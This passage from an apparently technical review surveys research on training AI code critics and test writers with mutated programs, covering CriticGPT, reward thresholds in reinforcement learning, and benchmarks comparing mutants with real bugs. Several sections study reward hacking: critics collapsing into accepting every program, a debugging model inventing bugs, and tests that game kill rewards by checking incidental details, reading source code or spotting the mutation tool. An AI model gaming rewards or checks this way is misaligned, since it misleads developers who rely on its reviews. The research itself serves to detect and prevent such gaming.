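A trained critic might gain more from mutants than Ribeiro and colleagues' result suggests. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is a useful comparison because it was trained mostly on bugs that people inserted by hand.

### Bugs inserted by hand

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors answers that ChatGPT had written to real coding questions. A contractor edited the code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code and made the bug harder to find if the critic caught it too easily. Each bug was supposed to escape the critic in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

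The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor judged whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial or false complaints, and how good it was overall. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The paper's token counts imply that the training data contained about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

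In the paper's illustration, a function returns a list of n empty lists, written `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which puts the same list in all n positions, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. A general-purpose mutation operator would not make this change, because doing so depends on knowing how Python repeats lists. A tool that keeps only killed mutants might also discard the bug, because with n = 3 both versions return a result equal to `[[], [], []]`, and a test that checks only this will pass.

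The contractors also wrote explanations, which a mutation tool's records lack, and matched the difficulty of the bugs to the current critic. A data builder could imitate this matching automatically by training the critic on killed mutants that it misses.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The gap does not measure how much skill CriticGPT lost on natural bugs, because the human reviewers did better on those bugs. The natural bugs were easier to find, since a person had already noticed each one.

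Comparisons with other models give better evidence that training on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones. A version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training found fewer of the natural bugs and made more false complaints than CriticGPT. In automated ratings by GPT-4, critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect these critics did worse because human raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for. A known bug may therefore help train a critic even if it is unlike the bugs the critic will later review.

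After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT still tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A search step partly made up for this by generating 28 partial or complete critiques and choosing one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false complaints. A critic trained on mutants could miss more types of error, since a mutation tool's operators cover fewer types than contractors do.

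The researchers also tried an early critic on difficult programming contest problems, where the faulty programs were a model's own failed attempts. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and the critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to each problem to find a correct one, but only one critique of each solution.

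### Paying for counterexamples

Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the contractors with mutation operators and the reward model with a program that checks counterexamples. They made one change to the reference solution for each MBPP problem. The operators swapped arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, shifted constants and list positions by one, and dropped conditions.

Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, each first learned from 1,059 worked examples to answer CORRECT, or BUGGY with a counterexample. This phase raised Qwen's rejection rate for mutants from 62 to 66 percent and its acceptance rate for correct programs from 71 to 80 percent. Its counterexamples were valid 73.5 percent of the time, up from 61 percent.

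Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| CORRECT, on any program | b = 0.3 |
| BUGGY with a valid counterexample | r, which varied between runs |
| BUGGY with an invalid counterexample | 0 |

The researchers knew which programs were mutants, but they deliberately rewarded every verdict of CORRECT without checking it, so each mutant stood for a bug that a project's tests would miss. They wanted to know when such a reward teaches a model to bluff, which here means accepting a faulty program because a verdict of CORRECT is always rewarded.

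The training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt eight times. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose r is 0.39 and the program is a mutant. Four answers are CORRECT, three are BUGGY with a valid counterexample and one is BUGGY with an invalid one. The average reward is:

(4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.39 + 0) ÷ 8 = 0.296

Each valid counterexample scores 0.094 above the average, and the invalid one scores 0.296 below it. These differences add up to −0.015 across the four BUGGY answers, so the update makes BUGGY slightly less likely, even though it was the right verdict and three of the four counterexamples were valid.

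If a valid counterexample earns a reward of r and p is the share of attempted counterexamples that are valid, an attempt earns p × r on average, while CORRECT earns b. On the mutants alone, the updates therefore favor BUGGY when p × r is greater than b. With b = 0.3 and p = 0.735, r must exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.735, or about 0.41.

### The pull of the correct programs

Half of the prompts contain correct programs, on which CORRECT earns 0.3 and BUGGY earns nothing. Training on these pushes the critic toward CORRECT, and part of the push carries over to the mutants, because an update on one prompt also changes the model's answers to similar prompts. Bottman and Oblomkov call this extra push κ (kappa). An update makes the critic more likely to reject mutants only if:

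p × r ÷ b > 1 + κ

The average reward for attempting a counterexample must exceed the certain reward for CORRECT by enough to offset the effect of the correct programs. This condition gives the direction of a single small update, not the result of a whole training run.

With these rewards, κ is:

κ = s × (weight of the correct programs ÷ weight of the mutants)

A program on which the critic answers BUGGY with probability h has a weight of h × (1 − h). The weight is greatest when the critic gives each verdict half the time and zero when it always gives the same verdict. The factor s compares how far updates on correct programs move the critic's verdict on mutants with how far updates on mutants move it. For Qwen, s was 0.89 and the ratio of weights was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92 at the start.

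Strictly, p is also an average weighted toward programs the critic is undecided about, which lowers it to 0.67 for Qwen. The reward needed at the start is therefore 1.92 × 0.3 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.86. As the critic becomes certain about the correct programs, their weight shrinks, κ falls and the reward needed drops back toward 0.41.

A value of s close to 1 means that the critic's verdicts on mutants and on correct programs move almost together. This may be especially likely with mutants, because each is nearly identical to a correct program in the same data. Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure s for other kinds of bug, so it is unclear whether s would differ for failed attempts by language models.

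### Dip, collapse and over-suspicion

The table shows the main runs. The last column averages the two shares to its left and was calculated from the published results. A critic that always gave the same verdict would score 50 percent in that column. Runs lasted 100 steps, except for the Phi run at a ratio of 1.25, which lasted 200.

| Model | r | p × r ÷ b | Mutants rejected at step 10 | Mutants rejected at the end | Correct programs accepted at the end | Average |
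|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | | | | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen | 0.39 | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen | 0.51 | 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen | 0.82 | 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Qwen | 1.23 | 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi, before reinforcement learning | | | | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi | 0.40 | 0.95 | 39% | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Phi | 0.53 | 1.25 | 42% | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
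| Phi | 0.85 | 2.00 | 55% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi | 1.27 | 3.00 | 72% | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, both critics ended up accepting almost every program. At 1.25, they did much the same at first because κ was still large. At step 30, Qwen rejected none of the mutants and Phi only 7 percent. Once κ faded, both rejected more mutants, but neither returned to its starting level. Stopping the Qwen run at step 30 would have made the collapse look permanent.

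At a ratio of 3, by contrast, the push toward BUGGY carried over from the mutants to the correct programs, and the critics accepted only 45 and 52 percent of those. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated, using the models from before reinforcement learning, that this would start at a ratio of about 2.2. On this data, therefore, almost no reward would have avoided both the early dip and the false alarms.

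Leaving out the correct programs removes the dip but makes the false alarms worse. In a run at 1.25 with mutants only, Qwen rejected 92 percent of test mutants by step 10 and all of them by step 20. By step 30 it also rejected every correct program.

### Better judgment or a different threshold

After reinforcement learning, the best averages in the table are only 3.5 points higher for Qwen and 2.5 points higher for Phi. Each share used to compute these averages has a margin of error of around 5 points, and each run used a single random seed, so the gains may be due to chance. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the critics answered BUGGY, not how well they distinguished mutants from correct programs. The worked examples had already raised Qwen's average by more, from 66.5 to 73 percent.

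The critics did get better at supporting their bug reports with valid counterexamples. At a ratio of 2, the share that were valid rose from 73 to 80 percent for Qwen and from 71 to 77 percent for Phi. This is useful wherever someone can check a counterexample, although new code usually has no reference solution for an automatic check.

A data builder can avoid the collapse on mutants by rewarding CORRECT only on the original programs, since the labels distinguish them from the mutants. The collapse could still occur on code without reliable labels, such as programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong. A reward chosen on mutants may also be too low for harder bugs. With r at 0.82, an attempt has a higher expected reward than CORRECT only if it succeeds more than 37 percent of the time. If the critic could demonstrate real faults only 30 percent of the time, r would have to exceed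 1 to make attempts worthwhile, even after κ had faded.

One possible remedy is to start with generous rewards for counterexamples and reduce them once the critic has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task, where a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Models that started with generous rewards correctly judged 78 to 82 percent of the statements that did not follow, compared with 20 to 47 percent for models trained at the same final reward throughout. They did not try the schedule on code.

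The logic task also gave some evidence that collapsed models retain information about the right answer. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterward. In ten collapsed models, the classifier still ranked a statement that logically followed above one that did not at least 92 percent of the time. Training had therefore changed the models' answers more than the information available inside them. If this also holds for code, a critic that accepts every program may still contain a usable signal of correctness.

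Bottman and Oblomkov cite two other recent projects that had related problems with rewards. In work by Zhan and colleagues (2026), a debugging model rewarded only for passing unit tests learned to invent bugs in correct code. Deng and colleagues (2026) found that a code judge rewarded only for its verdict favored the more common verdict without testing the program.

### No test on other bugs

Bottman and Oblomkov tested their critics only on bugs made by mutation. Their only test set for code had 337 mutants from 181 problems outside the training set and 337 matching correct programs. The same operators made the training and test mutants. MBPP has also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the original solutions and could notice changes to them. The results therefore show how rewards affect a critic's behavior on mutants, but not whether the critic would find mistakes made by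 a programmer or a language model.

*DeepMutants* shows how closely a detector can adapt to the mutation operator that made its training data. It trained the same small detector separately on two kinds of Java mutant. One tool replaced an operator with any other, so it could turn a comparison into an addition. The other chose a replacement of the same kind, such as `<=` for `<`. The table gives each detector's accuracy; guessing would score about 50 percent.

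| Training mutants | Any-operator mutants | Same-kind mutants | Real bugs and their fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator | 89.0% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Same kind | 70.2% | 73.4% | 59.7% |

Each detector did best on the kind of mutant it had trained on. The detector with the highest score in the table, 89 percent, was barely better than guessing on real bugs. Choosing replacements more carefully improved scores by only about 6 points on a set of 284 real bugs.

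He and colleagues found that mutants work better as preparation for training on real bugs than as a substitute for them. Their test set for wrong variables had 336 real bugs among more than 61,000 correct Python functions. A detector trained only on inserted bugs found about 119 of the real ones but raised nearly 3,500 warnings. After further training on 626 real bugs and about 119,000 correct functions, it found 46 bugs with only 71 warnings. A detector trained on the real bugs alone found none, and mixing both sets into one phase left precision below 6 percent because the inserted bugs greatly outnumbered the real ones. To check whether the realistic proportion of correct code explained the improvement, the researchers replaced the real bugs in the second phase with inserted ones. The detector then found only 21 bugs with 59 warnings, so the proportion reduced false alarms, but the real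 bugs also mattered. These were small models looking for one type of mistake, and a large language model might need fewer examples.

### Training a model to repair

Mutants have compared well with more realistic bugs when the task is repair. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues created bugs both with fixed rules and with language models. They had models insert bugs, rewrite functions from their descriptions, and undo past changes to a project. They did not ask for bugs in the rewritten functions, so the failures there were genuine mistakes.

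To compare these methods, the researchers took 1,000 bugs of each kind and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix them. They then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 507 successful repairs of each kind and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub projects.

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Median lines changed | Successful repairs by Claude | Real issues solved after training |
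|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40.2% | 0.00¢ | 5 | 745 | 8.6% |
| Model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 | 802 | 5.7% |
| Model's rewrite of a function | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 | 507 | 8.8% |
| Past change undone | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 | 557 | 9.2% |

Rule-based bugs trained the repair model about as well as mistakes a model made while rewriting code and bugs made by undoing a change. The three results differ by less than their reported uncertainty of almost 2 points each. The more realistic bugs cost far more to make. Dividing the cost per candidate by the share of candidates that broke a test gives about 11 cents per usable bug for rewriting, 16 cents for undoing a change, and practically nothing for the rules. Bugs that a model inserted on request were the easiest to repair and the least useful for training, so bugs are not better training data just because a language model wrote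 them.

In a separate comparison, models trained on easier and harder bugs performed about equally well, so difficulty does not explain the differences in usefulness. Performance did improve when the researchers kept the number of repairs of rule-based bugs at 700 but drew them from more projects, going from 4 to 25, 50 and then 100. Mutating more programs may therefore also help a critic more than making additional mutants of the same ones.

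These results apply less directly to the critic's main task of deciding whether a bug exists. The repair model always receives a description of the problem, can run the code, and learns from another model's successful work. Much of what it learns is how to search a project and edit files, which may depend little on how the bug arose. Its training data also contains no correct programs, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms.

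King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, applied the idea to loop invariants, statements that must hold before and after every pass through a loop. In `largest`, one invariant is that `best` is at least as large as every number checked so far. A verifier for the programming language Dafny uses invariants to prove programs correct. King and Koutavas altered correct invariants with 26 operators, kept those that made verification fail, and trained a small Gemma model to restore the original from the altered version and the verifier's error message. They then removed all the invariants from 472 other programs and gave the model one attempt to supply them for each method. The untrained model succeeded on 8.1 percent of the programs. Training on about 6,000 first-order mutants raised this to 36.7 percent, second-order mutants to 43.0 percent and fourth-order mutants to 44.7 percent,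 although the last increase was not statistically significant. About 3,000 examples in which the invariant was simply missing did just as well, at 44.3 percent, and combining them with all the mutants gave 48.1 percent. Training on the combined data also took about seven times as many steps, which may account for some of the gain. Like SWE-smith, this experiment trained a model to write and repair, not to judge. The result for second-order mutants is still a reason to try combined changes in a critic's training data. Bottman and Oblomkov used only single changes.

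## What changes when the critic has to write a test?

A critic can also report a fault by writing a test, which states an input and the result that the task requires:

```python
assert largest([1, 2]) == 2
```

A computer runs the test, so the verdict depends only on what the code does, not on how it looks. Researchers can therefore use mutants to score the critic's work the way they have always scored a tester's, and the coupling effect is again a claim about tests.

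A test requires more of the critic than the counterexamples that Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded, because the critic must also supply the correct result. But the same test can run on any program written for the task, including a whole set of mutants.

### Paying for kills

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used mutants from six families of rules to train an eight-billion-parameter model. The model writes tests one at a time, and each test earns a reward only for mutants that no earlier test has killed. A test that kills no new mutants receives a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer.

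For the four non-equivalent mutants of `largest`, a model that starts with [1, 2] gets a reward for three kills, and adding [2, 1] gets it a reward for the fourth. Adding [1, 2, 3] after that brings a penalty, because all four mutants have already been killed. When the researchers also rewarded repeated kills, the share of mutants killed on HumanEval+ fell from 74 to 65 percent. When they removed the penalty, the average suite grew from 6 tests to 14.

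Zhu and colleagues' tests killed 74 percent of the mutants, compared with 46 percent for tests from CodeRM-8B, an earlier test generator, but they were only slightly better at catching real mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used each set of tests to choose the best of ten programs that a language model had written for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. The chosen program was correct for 48.8 percent of the problems with their tests and 45.7 percent with CodeRM-8B's, a difference of five problems. With twenty programs to choose from, the difference was two problems.

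*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the reward carries over to real faults. It trains a model on rule-based mutants of about 10,500 Python functions, then tests it on wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The model writes a whole suite at once, and training credits each test for the mutants it is the first to kill. If three tests are credited with 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, the average is 14, so the model becomes more likely to write the first test and less likely to write the other two. All rows of the table use the same small Qwen model.

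| Training | Tests that pass on the correct program | Wrong submissions rejected | Tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| One reward for the whole suite | 21.2% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Method of Zhu and colleagues | 64.1% | 32.4% | 4.9 |
| Method of Huang and colleagues | 61.5% | 44.6% | 3.0 |

The untrained model rarely wrote correct expected values, and learning to do so probably accounts for much of the improvement over it. That cannot explain the gap between the last two rows, because the better method wrote slightly fewer correct tests. Its tests must have used inputs that exposed more bugs, so practice on mutants did help the model catch human mistakes.

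### When the expected result is wrong

In both systems, the model wrote tests for a program known to be correct. A critic reviews code that may be wrong, and like the models that Hamidi and colleagues studied, it may take the code's wrong output as the expected value. For example, given `max([0] + xs)`, it might write a test that expects 0 for [−1, −2]. That test kills the correct mutant `max([] + xs)`, so the critic is rewarded for a test that treats the fault as correct behavior.

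Language models often write tests with wrong expected values. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9 percent of the tests that language models wrote to block incorrect patches also failed on the correct patch. Training therefore needs a correct program to check each test against.

Checking a test against one correct program is still not enough, as a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows. SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. The correct fix changes the check that decides when to print brackets. A plausible but wrong fix simplifies the formula first, so that the example in the bug report no longer triggers the fault. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) compares three tests, all of which fail on the original bug:

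| What the test requires | Correct fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output for two formulas | accepts | rejects |
| Any output except the known wrong one | accepts | accepts |
| The simplified formula | rejects | accepts |

The researchers gave tests like these to an agent that repairs bugs. Strict, correct tests raised its success rate from 67.3 to 75.8 percent. Tests that accepted many wrong fixes made no difference, and tests that rejected the correct fix lowered the rate from 44.5 to 40.9 percent.

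An agent that writes both the fix and the test can also make the same mistake in each. In the study, 38.3 percent of the fixes and 27.7 percent of the tests were wrong. Both were wrong in 19.9 percent of cases, compared with the 10.6 percent expected if the errors had been independent.

The CoHarden system therefore has the agent write a first test before it changes any code. A language model later makes faulty variants, or mutants, of the agent's fix, and the agent strengthens the test if it accepts too many mutants that its previous version rejected. CoHarden fixed 69.4 percent of the bugs, compared with 62.4 percent without the early test and 61.0 percent without the mutants.

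### Mutants of the model's own patch

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a patch for a reported bug and a test for the patch. During training, fixed rules and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced eight variants of each patch. A variant of a wrong patch could easily be correct, so any variant that passed the project's official tests was removed. The model's test was supposed to detect the faults in the remaining variants and in the model's other failed attempts at the same bug.

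The reward for the test is the share of these faults that it detects, plus 0.5 if it detects all of them. The model loses 0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if the test rejects a correct patch. A test that detects six of eight faults but accepts a wrong patch therefore earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A correct patch earns 3 points, more than all the other parts of the reward combined.

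Training also gives each assertion in the test its own share of the credit:

credit = sum, over the mutants it detects, of (weight of the fault class ÷ number of assertions that detect the mutant)

The fault classes are boundaries, values, logic, control flow and effects. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.83 to [1, 2, 3], 1.33 to [2, 1] and 1.83 to [1, 2] for the four mutants of `largest`. The last assertion scores highest because it alone detects the `xs[2:]` mutant. A higher weight for boundary faults would increase its lead. The training also rewards tests that cover several fault classes, which discourages the model from writing many assertions about the same kind of mistake.

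The paper's worked example combines parts of two real runs. In it, a program wrongly rejects a legal separator in its input, and the model writes a short script that reproduces the failure before making a small fix. The eight mutants come from a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib that changed eleven lines: two boundary mutants, two value, two control-flow, one logic and one effects. A test that checked only that the reported input no longer caused an error would have caught at most one of them. The trained model's test checked specific results on several inputs and caught all eight.

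The table shows results on 270 bugs kept out of training. Precision is the share of correct patches among those that passed the model's tests.

| Training | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward without mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Full reward with rule-based mutants only | 40.4% | 35.0% |
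| Full reward without credit per assertion | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Removing the mutants lowered the score by 4.9 percentage points, or about 13 bugs. Rule-based mutants alone recovered nearly half of that loss and nearly half of the lost precision. The effect on the tests is clearer than the effect on repairs. After reinforcement learning, the median test contained eleven assertions, up from none. A test without assertions can reject a patch only by crashing.

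Even at the best precision, most accepted patches were wrong, mainly because correct patches were scarce. The trained model's tests accepted 80 percent of correct patches and 12.6 percent of wrong ones, which gives a precision of 41.7 percent if about one patch in ten is correct.

### A critic that sees the surviving mutants

Mutants can also guide a critic without training it. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that lists killed and surviving mutants in the model's prompt. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Jeff Otterson measured how much such a list helps, using five Python programs and mutants from the rule-based tool mutmut. Otterson preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before the experiments.

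Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first test suite for each program. A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then received the surviving mutants and wrote more tests for up to four rounds. The loop with the Claude critic produced no valid result for one program. On the other four, it killed every mutant that a single round of test writing killed, plus 105 more.

Part of that difference could have been luck, because each condition started from a newly written suite, and five such suites for one program killed between 29 and 45 of its 69 mutants. Otterson ran a second experiment with five starting suites for each of four programs, and every condition started from the same suites. The Claude critic killed an average of 78 percent of the mutants that the starting suites had missed, from 50 percent on one program to 99 percent on another. The comparison condition stopped after the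 first suite, so the experiment does not show how many of these mutants Claude would have killed with the same extra rounds but without a list of the surviving mutants.

The GPT critic killed a further 18 percent of the remaining mutants, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 35. One run supplied 39 of its 66 extra kills. In that run, Claude's first reply had the wrong format and its second reached the 32,000-token limit, so neither counted. Without this run, the advantage was 13 points. The GPT critic also cost less ($2.01 compared with $11.14), mainly because it wrote less. These results compare only two setups and don't establish that a critic from another company finds what the first model misses.

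An earlier analysis of the first experiment had made the GPT critic look far better than the Claude critic, with 217 mutants that only GPT killed and none that only Claude killed. A limit of 16,000 tokens had cut off Claude's longer replies without warning, and the software rejected the incomplete tests and recorded no kills. A review of the finished analysis found the error, which all the automatic checks had missed. After Otterson corrected it, the split was 5 to 0, which chance alone would produce about 6 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). Another fault had stopped some new tests from running. Either fault would also corrupt a training reward, because a mutant survives a test that never runs.

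### Protecting existing code at Meta

Otterson's loop discarded 19 tests because they failed on the original program. This rule is reasonable if the program is correct, but it also discards tests that expose real bugs in the program. A system that uses it can protect working code against future mistakes, but can't review code that may already be faulty.

Meta built its system, ACH, for that protective purpose. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls such tests "hardening" tests, because they pass today and catch possible future faults that existing tests would miss. ACH starts from a past privacy bug. A language model plants similar bugs in other code, then writes tests to catch them.

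*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* reports that Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes from products including Instagram and WhatsApp. The model produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. ACH's filter kept the 4,660 that probably changed the code's behavior, and these led to 571 new tests. Of those tests, 277 ran no new lines of code, so a filter based on coverage would have discarded nearly half.

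Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 140, or 73 percent. They rated 175 for relevance and considered only 36 percent definitely or possibly related to privacy. They often accepted the other tests for covering untested code or an awkward special case. Acceptance varied by team. Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests, while WhatsApp engineers accepted only 50 of 91, although they rated slightly more of theirs as relevant. The acceptance rate shows that engineers found the tests useful, but it doesn't measure how many real privacy bugs the tests later caught.

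Equivalent mutants only waste computing time here, because the engineers review tests rather than mutants. When used in a training reward, they lower every honest attempt's score by the same amount.

### Gaming the reward

A critic can "kill" an equivalent mutant by checking a detail that the task leaves open. For example, a test that requires the printed result for [1, 1.0] to be "1" kills the `>=` mutant of `largest`. The test would also reject other correct programs, but running it on the original cannot reveal this because the original passes.

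One guard is to run each test on several correct programs and penalize it for rejecting any of them. Mohsin and colleagues tried this for individual assertions. The tests then accepted 84 percent of correct patches, up from 78 percent, and still rejected about 88 percent of wrong ones. The paper's main results do not include this penalty.

In an extreme case, a test could read the function's source code and fail if anything had changed, which would kill every mutant without checking any behavior. Otterson similarly warns that tests could recognize the mutation tool from file locations or timing. Running the tests on harmless rewrites of the original function would expose a test that reads the source code, because it would reject those too.

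Rewarding crashes creates another loophole, since a test may crash for reasons unrelated to the fault. Mohsin and colleagues count a mutant as detected only when an assertion fails. When they counted crashes as well, the share of bugs fixed fell from 43.0 to 39.6 percent. But the rule excludes some valid detections. The test `largest([5]) == 5` exposes the `xs[1]` mutant by making it crash, so it would get no reward unless the critic added code to turn the crash into a failed assertion.

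A model can easily game a reward for coverage with an assertion such as `f(x) is not None`, which runs the code but checks almost nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore give coverage no weight. Zhu and colleagues add a small reward for specific assertions, but cap it so that the model cannot keep increasing it by writing more of them.

A model can also learn to catch only the kinds of mutant it practices on. When Mohsin and colleagues trained a model with rule-based mutants alone, its tests eventually killed every mutant for all the training bugs, but only 66 percent of new mutants for other bugs. When they added Claude's harder mutants, the tests killed every mutant for only 88 percent of the training bugs, but killed 85 percent of the new mutants.

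Real mistakes were even harder to catch. The fully trained model's tests rejected 74 percent of failed patches by other models, compared with 91 percent of mutants from familiar rules. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 62 and 80 percent, so training improved both by about the same amount and the gap remained.

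## Does a good score on mutants show that a critic finds real errors?

Mohsin and colleagues' tests caught mutants more often than real mistakes, and a critic that only reads code could show a similar gap. To measure that gap fairly, researchers need real bugs and mutants from the same programs, because otherwise one set may contain harder tasks.

### Two kinds of bug in the same 42 designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made this comparison with hardware designs in Verilog. Engineers use Verilog to describe digital circuits in code, which they can simulate before building the circuit. Each critic received a specification and one module, a self-contained part of a design, and had to judge whether the module was correct or buggy without simulating it.

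For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a mutant of that module and a real bug. Each real bug was a failed attempt at the same design by a Qwen2.5-Coder model. Each mutant had a single change, such as `!=` in place of `==`. Mahmud took both kinds of bug from a collection that Zhu and Ranawat (2026) built to study automatic repair in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*

Twelve models judged one module at a time, which gave 12 × 42 = 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 verdicts (5.6 percent) and the mutant in 9 (1.8 percent). They rejected 22 percent of the correct modules in the runs with real bugs and 21 percent in the runs with mutants. The correct modules were the same in both, so the difference is probably variation between runs.

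Mahmud used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the difference in missed bugs. The test counts only the cases in which a model caught one of a design's two bugs and missed the other. If real bugs and mutants were equally hard to catch, each would be the missed bug in about half of these cases. If models missed both bugs in three cases, for example, they would have missed only the real bug in 25 cases and only the mutant in 6. With equally hard bugs, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Mahmud also reports a probability below 0.001.

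The test treats the 504 verdicts as independent, but they concern only 42 real bugs and 42 mutants, so a few difficult designs could account for many of the misses. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants. But ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, so the direction of the result does not depend on Llama.

The size of the gap depends on the mutation operators. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses came from one operator, which swaps the two results of a condition so that the circuit outputs `b` where it should output `a`. The models missed 5 percent of these mutants, almost the same rate as for the real bugs, and less than 1 percent of the others. The real bugs came from fairly old models, and current models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

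### Six bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud's main test set originally had 120 pairs of correct and faulty modules. A check of the faulty modules with almost correct output found six that had no logic error and failed only because of how the simulator works.

Three of them contained an instruction to wait before changing an output. The wait was so long that the simulator compared the old value with the reference's output. Tools that turn Verilog into a circuit ignore such waits. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. In two of these, the reference set its output to zero before the first tick of the clock, which the specification did not require. All twelve models rightly judged the third of these modules correct.

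These six modules caused 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Removing them lowered the share of missed bugs from 8.2 to 4.3 percent. Real bugs can therefore have the same labeling problem as equivalent mutants, even when a test fails.

Zhu and Ranawat found that counting the first comparison in a simulation can reverse a conclusion. They had GPT-5.5 repair 79 mutants, with and without the specification. When they compared every clock cycle, the specification seemed to lower the success rate from 76 to 65 percent. When they skipped only the first comparison, the specification raised the rate from 91 to 99 percent. A mathematical check of whether the circuits were equivalent agreed with the second result.

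### From 0.847 to 0.066

A much larger gap appears in Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. They tested five language models on 100 mutants and on 50 real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The main measure was the F1-score, with precision as the share of the critic's comments that point to a labeled bug and recall as the share of labeled bugs that it finds:

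F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a critic makes ten comments on code with eight labeled bugs, and six of those comments each identify a different bug, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1-score is 0.67. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the mutants and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

The changes with mutants were also much shorter, typically 5 lines compared with 117 for a real pull request. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor of the score, because F1 was at least 0.657 on changes of up to 50 lines and at most 0.070 on longer ones. But no change with a mutant was longer than 40 lines, so all 48 of the longer changes were real pull requests. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of bug.

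The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers collected pull requests that fixed bugs, and a program labeled the removed or changed lines as the bugs' locations. Some of those lines were probably changed only to tidy unrelated code. By the paper's totals, each real pull request had nearly five labels, while Haiku wrote an average of two comments on each. If each comment can match only one label, Haiku could not have matched much more than 40 percent of the labels even with perfect comments. The paper also does not make clear whether the models saw each fix as merged or in reverse. If they saw it as merged, the change they reviewed removed the faulty lines, so a good reviewer would have no reason to complain.

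Haiku did far better on another set of 50 real pull requests with better labels, where people had chosen the comments a reviewer should make. Its F1-score was 0.364. That is still less than half its score on mutants, but a gap as large as twelvefold reflects the labels and the length of the changes more than mutation. One of the three authors works for VibeOps, which offers automated code review, and the study used the company's review prompt.

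### How many real defects current critics find

Two benchmarks from late 2026 avoid the problem with fixes by tracing each known bug back to the pull request that introduced it. The critic then reviews that pull request without being told about the bug.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *CR-Bench-v2* for 174 bugs in open-source Python projects. The best systems they tested found about a third of them. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8 percent, although the language models that judged its comments rated 78 percent of the comments useful. A high usefulness rating therefore doesn't show that a critic finds the serious defect.

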